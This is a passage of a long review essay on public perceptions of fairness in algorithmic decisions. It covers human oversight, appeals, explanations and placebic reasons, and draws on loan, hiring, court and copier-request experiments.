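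The researchers also used mediation analysis, as Lind and colleagues had, to try to find out where the gap came from. Participants' beliefs about how accurate the decision maker was accounted for about 29% of it, beliefs about how thoroughly it considered the facts for 27%, beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a good opportunity to state his case for only 2%. On these figures, people rate machines lower mainly because they expect worse decisions from them, which supports the instrumental account. If that is right, better machines should eventually close the gap, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

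The estimates are open to doubt because they depend on the unverifiable assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. To answer the question about voice, onlookers also had to guess how John felt, and being ignored probably matters more to the person it happens to.

Greater accuracy may not reassure people either. The descriptions presented the human and the algorithm as equally expert, each able to predict "to a very high degree of accuracy", but participants still trusted the algorithm's accuracy less. Showing people the algorithm's past results might work better than telling them it is accurate, but those results would include mistakes, and Dietvorst's forecasters turned away from the model after seeing it make them.

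### How much of the decision a human has to make

Public agencies seldom leave a decision entirely to a machine. More often, an official sees an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked how much human involvement is needed. They described four ways to decide where to send police, whom to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. A human could decide alone, use an algorithm's prediction as extra information, mostly follow the prediction, or play no part.

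Participants thought it fairest when the official treated the prediction as extra information, and least fair when the machine decided alone. They rated the procedures in between similarly, whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it. Beliefs about accuracy again explained part of the pattern, and it would make sense to expect the best decisions from an official who has an algorithm's prediction and still thinks for herself. Participants judged the procedures without knowing how any case came out, so these are opinions about policy rather than reactions to an adverse decision.

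In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people how fair they found decisions in arbitration, bail and sentencing cases. Either a human or an algorithm decided alone, or a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Even minimal human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Their 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but viewed a human and an AI deciding together much like a human alone.

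The joint paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. An agency could have an official glance at each automated refusal and put the official's name on it. If real applicants react as these participants did, they would find this about as fair as a careful human decision, even though any errors in the algorithm would still go through. Their satisfaction would leave them poorly protected, because public opinion would give the agency no reason to pay for a proper review.

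Adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because people who expect unfair treatment from officials are less reassured when one is added to the process. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review earlier studies that fit this idea. In one, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police had few Black members. In another, students thought an algorithm would be fairer and less biased than a human committee for university admissions. People's apparent attitudes to machines may partly reflect how they see the humans those machines would replace.

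### Why a machine must give reasons that a human need not

The reasons for a human decision can be just as hard to find out. A landlord who turns someone down after a viewing may not know why, and an American jury normally convicts without giving reasons. People still complain more about "black box" algorithms than about landlords who can't explain their decisions.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, attribute this resistance partly to an illusion that we understand how other people make decisions. They asked people to rate how well they understood a decision process, had them try to explain it, and then asked for a second rating. Such ratings usually fall because people notice how little they can explain. They fell further when the decision maker was a human than when it was an algorithm, which means people had overestimated their understanding of humans more.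 Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another person does it the same way. That assumption is harder to make about software.

An applicant who receives an unexplained refusal from a loan officer may know no more about the reasons than if a scoring system had refused her. But she may feel better informed, and so may not ask for an explanation.

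Philosophers disagree about whether the different treatment is justified. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many demands on algorithms are unrealistically high. When a judge explains a sentence, people accept an account of what the judge believed and was trying to achieve. They don't ask how the judge's brain produced the decision, and they tolerate the fact that people often make up reasons afterwards. On this view, an algorithm's users owe the affected person a comparable practical explanation, not a description of the internal computation. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is justified in some kinds of situations, and apply their argument to cases such as automated transport.

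There are reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people when they make decisions about people's lives. Explaining a person's decision by their beliefs and aims is useful because everyone knows roughly how people think and what mistakes they tend to make. That knowledge doesn't help much in predicting what a formula will overlook. A letting agent who met Louis could have asked how she planned to pay the rent, and would have heard about the voucher. A screening score that overlooks vouchers also affects applicants to every landlord who relies on it, whereas a landlord who overlooks them affects only their own applicants.

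Algorithms are also easier to examine than people. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who notes that nobody can reliably test a judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. Investigators with access to an algorithm can run that test thousands of times, so it seems reasonable to ask for more from an algorithm than from a judge. But such an audit would not tell a particular applicant why the system refused her.

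Zerilli and colleagues still have a point about the practical explanation. To object to her score, Louis needed only a list of what the formula counted and left out, not its source code. She could fairly have asked a human landlord for the same kind of list.

Ordinary people may not hold the double standard as firmly as this debate implies. In the bail experiment, understandable reasoning helped human judges as much as machines. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found that reasons helped automated decisions more. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university place. Some decisions came with a reason specific to the case, such as that the mother's chosen daycare centres had no free places. Compared with no reason, such a reason raised fairness ratings on a 7-point scale by 0.82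 points when an official had decided and by 1.22 points when the process was automated. The gap between human and automated decisions shrank from around half a point or more to about 0.2.

The two studies may disagree because Henning and Langenbach showed people an actual reason, while Chen and colleagues only described the reasoning as easy to follow. In both studies, people also wanted reasons from human decision-makers. Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated decision with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision with none.

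## What loan and job applicants want from an automated decision

A bank or employer can add an explanation, human involvement or a right of appeal to an automated decision. These often come together, so it is hard to tell which ones applicants care about. Two experiments, one about a loan and one about hiring, varied them separately. Both found that people value explanations and appeals, but their findings on human involvement seem to conflict.

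### One refused loan in 24 versions

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer who applied for a loan on a bank's website. The bank asked for details such as income, credit score and number of dependents, and emailed Kim a refusal a few hours later. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in four ways:

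- Explanation: about half the participants learned only what information the bank had asked for. The rest also read how much each item had counted for or against Kim, along with three counterfactual explanations. Kim would have got the loan by asking for 5% less, earning 10% more or having a "Very Good" credit score.
- Human oversight: either an AI system handled every application, or a bank employee made the final decision whenever the system had low confidence.
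- Appeal: Kim either had no appeal, could send objections and new information to the same decision maker, or could ask a different human to decide again from the original information.
- Stakes: the loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Participants then answered several questions about informational fairness and several about procedural fairness. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.22. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for, excluding variation due to the other features. An appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, with an effect size of 0.14, which is large by the usual rule of thumb.

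Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. A rough calculation from the reported test suggests any benefit was probably smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The stakes did not change the effects of explanations, oversight or appeals.

The effect of explanations is less impressive than it looks. People judged informational fairness by answering whether the bank had given Kim thorough, reasonable, tailored and understandable information, and those who had just read a list of weights could hardly say no. Similarly, the appeal had by far its largest effect on answers about whether Kim could get the decision corrected.

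Participants thought Kim had more voice with an appeal than without one, but on balance they still thought Kim had no real say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a human. They also rated Kim's influence over the outcome negatively in all three cases.

Participants rated the two kinds of appeal similarly for procedural fairness, although the appeals would help different people. Someone whose application left out an important fact needs to be able to add it, because a new decision maker who sees only the original form will miss it too. A new decision maker may be more useful to someone whose information the system weighed badly. If applicants are as indifferent between the two as these participants, a company can offer whichever appeal is cheaper without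 losing much goodwill, even if it is the wrong one for most of its users.

Participants also rated the decision's overall fairness. Each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. These are correlations, but they suggest that a bank which explains its refusals but allows no appeal is addressing the less important kind of fairness.

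### What people wrote about Kim

In written comments, 115 of the 133 participants who got no explanation said the bank should give a detailed one, and 34 wanted it to tell Kim what to do differently. Of the 134 who got an explanation, 51 still wanted to know more about the process or the system, such as whether its programmers had built in a bias. Another 23 worried that more detail would make the explanation harder to understand.

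Seventy-five people asked for more human involvement, including some who had read the version that already included a human. Many wanted Kim to be able to talk to someone. One participant thought that a human who saw how close Kim had come to qualifying "would have just let it slide". Others liked the automation. Forty-seven mentioned its speed, 44 said it treated everyone alike, and 39 said it removed human prejudice. One wrote that the process was fair since "it can't be biased because it's AI".

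These comments may help explain why adding human oversight made no difference on average. A person who can make an exception for Kim can also make one for someone else. Participants who read that a human oversaw the process rated it as slightly less consistent and slightly more biased than those who read that it was fully automated.

Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 other people what they would contest about a similar refusal. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or how they were weighted, and only ten named the use of AI. Many apparently wanted to argue about the reasons for the decision, as they might have with a human lender.

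### Choosing between hiring systems

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them. Three quarters of them said that an AI system had evaluated them before. The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features that vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Everyone made eight choices, and one of them looked like this:

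| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI decides alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Human evaluation on request from the start | Available | Available |
| Human re-review after a rejection | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

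To get a human decision and an explanation here, a job seeker has to accept three times as many wrongful rejections. Any single choice says little about which feature made the difference. But because the features vary independently, the others average out over thousands of choices. Job seekers chose 58% of the systems that offered an appeal (the re-review after a rejection) and 42% of those that did not. An appeal therefore raised the probability of choosing a system by about 16 percentage points, or 0.156 to be exact. The other effects work the same way:

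| Change to the system | Rise in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 0.156 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start (opt-out) | 0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
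| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

If these effects simply add up, System B in the example gains 0.287 for the human and 0.128 for the explanation, and loses 0.285 for its extra errors. That leaves it 0.130 ahead, so about 63% of job seekers would choose it.

The bias audit came last, although an audit can lead an employer to fix a fault that affects thousands of applicants. Wang and colleagues point out that an audit gives individual applicants nothing they can use. Job seekers also valued an explanation slightly less than an appeal. An explanation by itself doesn't reverse a rejection, and participants were promised a "meaningful" explanation without being shown what it would say.

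### Do people value an appeal only because it corrects errors?

The experiment mainly tested the instrumental account, which predicts that an appeal is worth more when there are more errors to correct. If appeals reverse a fixed share of a system's wrongful rejections of qualified applicants, they help three times as many people when the system wrongly rejects 30% as when it wrongly rejects 10%. The increase in choice probability from offering an appeal should then also triple, from about 0.08 to about 0.23.

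In fact it hardly changed. Between the lowest and the highest error rate, the effect of an appeal grew by 0.001.

A small or noisy study can easily miss a real change, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. For appeals, the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, well within those limits. The opt-out, the audit and the explanation passed the same test.

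The limit of 0.05 is a judgement call and rather generous, since it is almost a third of an appeal's total effect. But appeals and opt-outs also passed with a limit of 0.03, and the tripling in the example would have meant a rise of about 0.16.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by error correction alone. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections changed the probability of choosing a system by about 0.014. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, an appeal should therefore be worth at most about 0.14, even if it corrected every one of those errors. Job seekers valued an appeal at 0.150, as though it would correct them all. This comparison is rough, because effects in a conjoint experiment are not exact exchange rates.

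A human sees the applications AI would reject if it only makes suggestions, but not if it screens first. Job seekers preferred the suggestion-only arrangement by 0.030. On the instrumental account, this preference should also grow with the number of errors, but it changed by just 0.005.

These results are hard to explain with a simple version of the instrumental account. They fit the relational account, which holds that an appeal shows respect for the applicant no matter how often the system errs. But they don't prove it, because Wang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt respected, and several other explanations would also account for the pattern.

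One reason applicants may value an appeal is that they want the job whether or not they deserve it. An appeal gives everyone a second chance, including people whom the system rejected correctly. Job seekers in the experiment learned how many qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected, but not how many people it rejected in total. Someone who just wants another try has a self-interested reason to value an appeal, whatever the error rate.

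Wang and colleagues raise another possibility, that people expect less of appeals at a company whose system makes many mistakes. There would be more errors to correct but a lower chance of correcting each one, and these effects could cancel out. People might also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate suggests.

Finally, participants may not have considered how the features affect one another's value. Judging by the payment, the average participant spent about five minutes on the whole survey. At that speed, people may just count the attractive features on each side, which would make an appeal worth the same whatever the error rate. Counting would also explain why most of the other features barely interacted. So the flat result could reflect how people fill in surveys as much as what they want from employers.

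The exception was human involvement, which failed the equivalence test. Its effect was 0.285 when systems wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. If the instrumental account were right, the effect should have risen with the error rate. The drop was not statistically significant in an alternative analysis, so it is weak evidence.

### A human who decides and a human who checks

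Adding a human did not make Kim's loan decision seem fairer, but job seekers cared more about having a human involved than about any other procedural feature. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their systems specified who makes the decision, while Kim's bank used a human to supervise. Another reason they suggest is that they made people choose, while Yurrita and colleagues asked for ratings.

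The human's role differs between the two scenarios. The employee at Kim's bank saw only the cases in which the AI system was unsure, and the story did not say whether Kim's was one of them. In the hiring experiment, "human decides" suggests that a person will make the final decision.

If AI screens applicants first and a human decides among those who pass, the many who fail get no more human attention than if AI had decided alone. Job seekers still valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human considers everybody (0.257 against 0.287). Perhaps they imagined themselves passing, or reacted to the words "human decides" without working out which applications a human would see.

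The job seekers also rated how acceptable each system was, and their ratings put the features in a similar order to their choices. So asking for ratings does not by itself hide how much people value a human. But the job seekers always saw two systems side by side, whereas each of Kim's judges saw only one.

The style of an explanation can matter more when people are able to compare several. *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested four styles of explanation for automated refusals, including a list of influential factors, a counterfactual explanation and a description of a similar past customer. In one experiment, 325 people saw either a single style throughout or no explanation, and the style they saw made little difference to how just they found the decisions. In another, 65 people read about applicants whom four companies had turned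 down, each explaining its decision in a different style. Here the style clearly made a difference, and decisions explained by comparison with a past customer were rated the least just.

Refused applicants seldom have a second system to compare, so they may care less about the absence of a human than the 0.287 figure suggests, unless they know that a competitor has one.

In *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*, Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026) asked 224 participants to judge ethically sensitive decisions from the recipient's point of view. Participants rated the procedure as less just when a human and an AI system decided together than when either decided alone, a result that neither experiment would lead us to expect. Explanations improved the ratings of all three arrangements, but joint decisions were still rated lower. How benevolent the decision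 maker seemed largely explained the differences. Merz and colleagues call the reaction "Hybrid Dysphoria", a discomfort with not knowing exactly how the human and the machine share the work.

Most of the other evidence conflicts with the result of Merz and colleagues. In the court studies by Demir and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, people rated mixed decisions much like human ones. Those participants were onlookers, and people receiving the decisions might feel differently. But the job seekers, who were choosing for themselves, strongly preferred a mixed system to AI alone. Merz and colleagues had only 224 participants, so their result could be a fluke, or it could be specific to the decisions they studied.

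If the difference holds up, ambiguity could plausibly explain it. The hiring systems made clear that a human decides, but a letter saying that "our team and our AI tools" reviewed an application leaves the applicant unsure whom to blame and whom to persuade. Researchers could test this by varying only whether the letter names the person who made the final decision.

### When an explanation makes things worse

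In all these studies, people either liked explanations or were indifferent to their style. But an explanation can reveal something the affected person dislikes.

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 groups use an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person entered how much they wanted each item. After the algorithm divided the items, participants rated how fair their share was on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated it again after seeing how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for and received, and a third time after a chance to change the division together.

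Among the 44 people who had at first found their own share fair, the explanation lowered the average rating from 6.50 to 5.89. Among the other 27, it raised the average from 3.56 to 4.04. Some of this is probably a statistical artifact, because people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. The average for all 71 people avoids that problem, and it fell only slightly, from about 5.4 to 5.2.

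The interviews offer better evidence that the explanation changed some people's minds in each direction. Some had assumed that everyone got their first choice, and were less happy once they saw that others had done much better or much worse. Others had felt they got too little until they saw that the shares were about equal in value. One woman had wondered whether she got so many items because of her sex, and then learned that the other person had wanted only a few particular things. A lender that explained its decisions in this much detail would presumably get the same mixture of relief and new complaints, which gives an institution with something to hide a reason to explain less.

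The explanation also led twelve people to blame any unfairness on what participants had entered rather than on the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". Seven found it hard to tell their group that they were unhappy, because they had done well according to the numbers. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes that explanations will help people contest decisions. An applicant who is shown a list of weights may see a refusal as arithmetic and feel that she has nothing left to argue about, even if she thinks the weights are wrong.

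Being able to change the division helped much more than the explanation did. The average rating of people's own shares rose to about 6.0, although only about a fifth of the groups changed anything. Some participants said that they had tried to find a better division and failed, which convinced them that the original was reasonable. Others valued hearing why someone wanted an item. But everybody had already seen the explanation by then, so the experiment didn't test the effect of control without it. A refused applicant also can't change the decision the way participants could rearrange the snacks, because the bank would have to agree.

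Interviews by Binns and colleagues with 19 people in a British city help explain which reasons people find acceptable. When a bank refused a man a loan but told him how much more he would need to earn, one participant approved, saying it was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". People were less forgiving when a decision depended on something the applicant could not change, or on how other people had behaved. One complained that the decision was "reducing a human being to a percentage", and another that there was "no sense of negotiation".

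Counterfactual explanations tell applicants what to change, so they work well for those who want alternatives. They don't help someone who objects to being judged by statistics about other people, and making the statistics clearer could strengthen that objection.

### Explanation or accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 people in all, of how much the public values explainable AI. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately", for 20 uses. On a 5-point scale, the typical rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that made the decision and systems that only advised a human, so people did not regard a human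 decision maker as a substitute for an explanation.

People valued explanations more when the stakes were high and when the system was allocating something scarce. But when people in two of the later studies had to choose between an explanation and accuracy, it was under these same conditions that they put accuracy first. Loans and jobs are often both important and scarce, so on this evidence applicants might accept an unexplained decision from a more accurate system.

 

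*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members, that spent five days weighing accuracy against explainability. In healthcare, the jurors preferred the more accurate systems. Outside healthcare, they valued explainability as much as accuracy, or more. One reason they gave was that explanations help people learn and do better next time. This is an argument about recourse, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected is no better prepared for her next application, while a patient with a correct diagnosis can get treatment without following the reasoning behind it.

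The job seekers valued an explanation about as much as a nine-percentage-point drop in wrongful rejections. If a company's most accurate system is only two or three points better than one it can explain, many applicants would probably prefer the explainable one.

### Choosing before anything has gone wrong

Only the people who divided snacks won or lost anything in these experiments. Yurrita and colleagues deliberately had participants judge a decision about someone else, Kim, because people tend to call a process fair when it favours them. But these participants could think calmly about whether the bank had been consistent, which is harder for someone who has just lost a house.

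The job seekers were at least judging systems they might face themselves, but they chose before any decision had been made. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that results matter most to people at that stage. If so, the hiring experiment should have brought out instrumental motives, which makes it more surprising that the value job seekers placed on an appeal did not vary with the error rate. The experiment may also understate how much people want an explanation after a rejection, since procedures matter more when the outcome is bad.

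Job seekers also judged these features without facing their drawbacks. A real appeal takes time and effort and may fail, and a human evaluation may take weeks. Job seekers who read that an appeal was "available" learned nothing about how often appeals succeed or whether the reviewer catches errors. An employer could therefore win them over with an appeal that never changes a decision, at least until they tried to use it.

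People may also put up with a system they have doubts about. On a 5-point scale, the job seekers averaged 2.85 on whether employers have the right to use AI in hiring, but 3.24 on whether they would apply to an employer that does. About 8% doubted that employers have this right and still intended to apply. People who need work can't be choosy, so a steady flow of applications doesn't show that applicants accept how an employer decides.

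## Explanations that satisfy people but tell them nothing

The job seekers in the hiring experiment valued a "meaningful explanation" without seeing one. An employer could promise one and then tell an applicant only that their profile did not meet its criteria. That would be a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information. Psychologists first studied whether people accept such explanations in an experiment at a photocopier.

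### Cutting in at the copier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter made the request in one of three ways:

- No reason: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: the same request, plus "because I have to make copies".
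- Real reason: the same request, plus "because I'm in a rush".

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. These are the numbers who agreed:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

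For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues thought people agreed out of habit to small requests that came with a reason, without attending to what the reason was. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than no reason. The real reason did better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The famous part of this result rests on five people, the difference between 9 and 14 out of 15. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19. The true figure could plausibly be from about zero to 70, so it is not certain that the size of the favour mattered. Across all 120 people, 38% agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty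 one and 63% when given a real one, though Gelman points out that people often retell the study as if any reason would do.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at copiers. The two that reused the original requests did not reproduce the 1978 pattern. In the other, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". They evidently listened to the reason, and they preferred one the speaker could not help, much as employees respond better to excuses than to justifications. The wording and conditions differed from the original, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

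Langer and colleagues also tested letters, which is how many refusals arrive. They mailed a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. Doctors returned it more often when the covering letter followed a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature (55% against 32%). People from the directory returned it less often when the letter followed such a form (20% against 37%). The researchers suggested that this group was used to different kinds of letters, but they proposed this only after seeing the results.

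### Learning when to claim a pension

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared empty and informative explanations on a task that let them measure what people learned. They asked 189 Americans to work out when someone should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, which pays more per month to people who claim later. Participants practised on ten invented cases. Each case gave the person's age, lifespan and pension entitlement, and some were about couples. After each answer, the screen showed the best claiming age and how far off the participant was.

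A third of the participants saw nothing more. The others also read a message that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an "AI agent". For someone who should wait until 70 to file, the placebic message was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", which only repeats the answer. The informative message was "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", plus a statement that waiting would increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without messages, for a bonus that shrank with each year their answers were off.

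On these new cases, people who had read informative messages missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic messages (p = .0025). If the two kinds of message worked equally well, a gap at least that large would appear in about 1 in 400 such experiments.

People who had read no messages were off by 2.87 years. The informative group's error was smaller, but not significantly so (p = .073), while its bonus was significantly larger (p = .036). The two measures can disagree because the bonus fell to zero at four years of error, so reducing an error from seven years to five earned nothing. The real explanations therefore helped only modestly. Some of their advantage over the placebic ones came from the placebic group doing slightly worse than people with no explanation, which may have been chance.

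Participants then filled in a survey with 7-point scales. Those who had read placebic messages were as satisfied with the agent as those who had read informative ones. An equivalence test, the method the hiring study used for appeals, ruled out a difference of more than half a point, though only just (p = .048).

The survey also asked how well the practice had prepared people and how much the explanations had helped them understand. Neither rating differed significantly between the two groups, but the researchers could not show that they were equal either. The group given informative messages rated the explanations 0.30 standard deviations more helpful. An experiment with 63 people per group would miss a real difference of that size about six times in ten, so participants may have had a faint sense that the informative messages were more useful.

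Shymanski and colleagues had also expected placebic messages to please people more than no messages, but found no sign of this (p = .61). However, people without messages had no agent to rate, so the comparison used only the questions about how well the practice had prepared them. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether empty reasons please people.

People who made smaller errors did rate the practice more highly (a correlation of −.39 between error and rating), and the explanations too (−.32). However, they had seen their error and bonus after every test answer, feedback that a refused applicant does not get, so they may simply have been happier because they had done well. Satisfaction with the agent was practically unrelated to performance (−.07).

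*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier chess puzzle experiment in which the same researchers saw a similar split. After a mistake, some learners read "This move is the most advantageous" and others read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The learners given empty explanations did well in practice, but their scores fell by 21% on a test without help. Those given informative explanations kept up their scores and did significantly better on the test. In the survey, satisfaction did not differ significantly between these groups or a third that got no explanations. The chess evidence is weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes.

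### Trusting an empty reason

An explanation that teaches nothing might still make people trust a system. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten read how the app worked out calories and nutritional needs.

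On most questions about trust, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with either kind of explanation. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. So the empty explanations seem to have changed what people did as well as what they thought of the app.

With only ten people in each group, this result is no more than a hint. The placebic explanations also had some content. In one, people read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". This explains nothing about the salad but claims that the salad is the best choice, and the four people who picked it said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to the promise rather than to the form of an explanation. Many refusal letters make a similar promise by assuring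 people of a careful review.

People may also be readier to trust an empty reason when they think a human stands behind it. *In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) had 491 people use a website that posed as an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. Some believed that humans had written the system's rules, while others believed that it had learned them from data. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, empty ("placebic") explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. Everyone was using a computer, so "from a human" here means that humans had made the rules.

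One possible reason is that people assume a human rule-maker had something sensible in mind and fill in the missing reason themselves. They can't do this as easily for a rule that software found in data. If that is right, empty reasons should satisfy people less when modern scoring systems make the decision, since many of these systems learn from data. A company could avoid this problem by having an employee sign the letter.

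*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which adding an explanation did not raise people's reported trust in any of three systems, and lowered it for the most accurate one. People distrusted the system that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation came with it. They could compare its answers with their own, which someone refused a loan usually can't do.

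### When the reader has lost something

The participants in these experiments were learners or users, and the most they could lose from an empty explanation was a little bonus money or a few minutes at a copier. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app and left high-risk decisions to later research. It is therefore doubtful how far the results apply to someone who has just lost a home or a benefit.

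The copier experiment suggests, weakly, that an empty reason stops working once people have something at stake. So does Skarlicki, Folger and Gee's finding that polite but empty messages made bad outcomes seem more unfair. On this evidence, a rejected tenant would read her letter closely and be annoyed that it explained nothing. Comment moderation, where a moderator may remove what someone has written, is closer to her situation than a diet app. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2022 study by E. J. Lee and three co-authors in which placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but did not have that effect for AI moderators.

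But reading closely helps only if the reader can tell what is missing. Everyone knows that people use copiers to make copies, but few tenants know how a screening company calculates its scores, so "your score was below our minimum" may sound like a full answer to them. In the chess experiment, learners did not rate the informative explanations as more helpful than the empty ones. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the learners knew too little about chess to recognise a good explanation. An applicant may care far more than those learners did and still be no better at judging an explanation.

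Accepting a refusal also takes less effort than giving up a place at the copier, which means having to wait. A refused applicant has to act only if she disagrees, by finding out how to appeal, collecting documents and perhaps missing work. An empty reason could therefore keep her from appealing just by making an appeal seem pointless, even if it did not convince her that the decision was right.

An experiment could settle this by inviting people to apply for a paid task and having an automated system reject some of them. Researchers would randomly vary whether the rejection came with no reason, an empty reason or a real one, and whether the task paid $2 or $100. In half the cases, the system would rely on a wrong entry in the person's file. Researchers would then record how satisfied people were, whether they appealed and whether they found the wrong entry. Afterwards, the researchers could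 pay everyone in full.

If high stakes make people see through empty reasons, an empty reason should reduce appeals when $2 is at stake but not when $100 is. If it also reduces $100 appeals among people whose files contain an error, it is keeping them from a correction they are owed. To detect a 20-point change in its effect on appeals, the experiment would need roughly 200 people for each of the six combinations of letter and payment, or about 1,200 in all, ten times as many as in the copier study.

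### Testing what people can do with an explanation

In Shymanski and colleagues' survey about the agent, people were just as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones. Only the test on new cases clearly showed that one kind of explanation had taught people more. A bank that surveyed its customers the same way, without such a test, would have no reason to replace its empty explanations.

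Satisfaction ratings differ between some types of explanation. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones (d = 0.76), and less satisfied with causal explanations than with none. These ratings can help when choosing between two explanations that inform people equally well, but they cannot show that either explanation informs people.

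Professionals, too, can like explanations that make little difference to them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses and shift planners generally liked an AI system's explanations for its staffing advice, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they took the advice or how confident they felt.

A lender could test its explanations quite cheaply. To test whether they help with recourse, it could show people an explained refusal and ask which of several changes, such as a smaller loan or a higher income, would have reversed it. It can check their answers by running the changed applications through its system. To test whether the explanations help with contestation, it could put a wrong figure in some of the files and count how many people notice that the decision was based on a mistake. An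 explanation may pass the first test and fail the second, because someone can learn that she needs to earn 10% more without learning that the lender has recorded her income wrongly.

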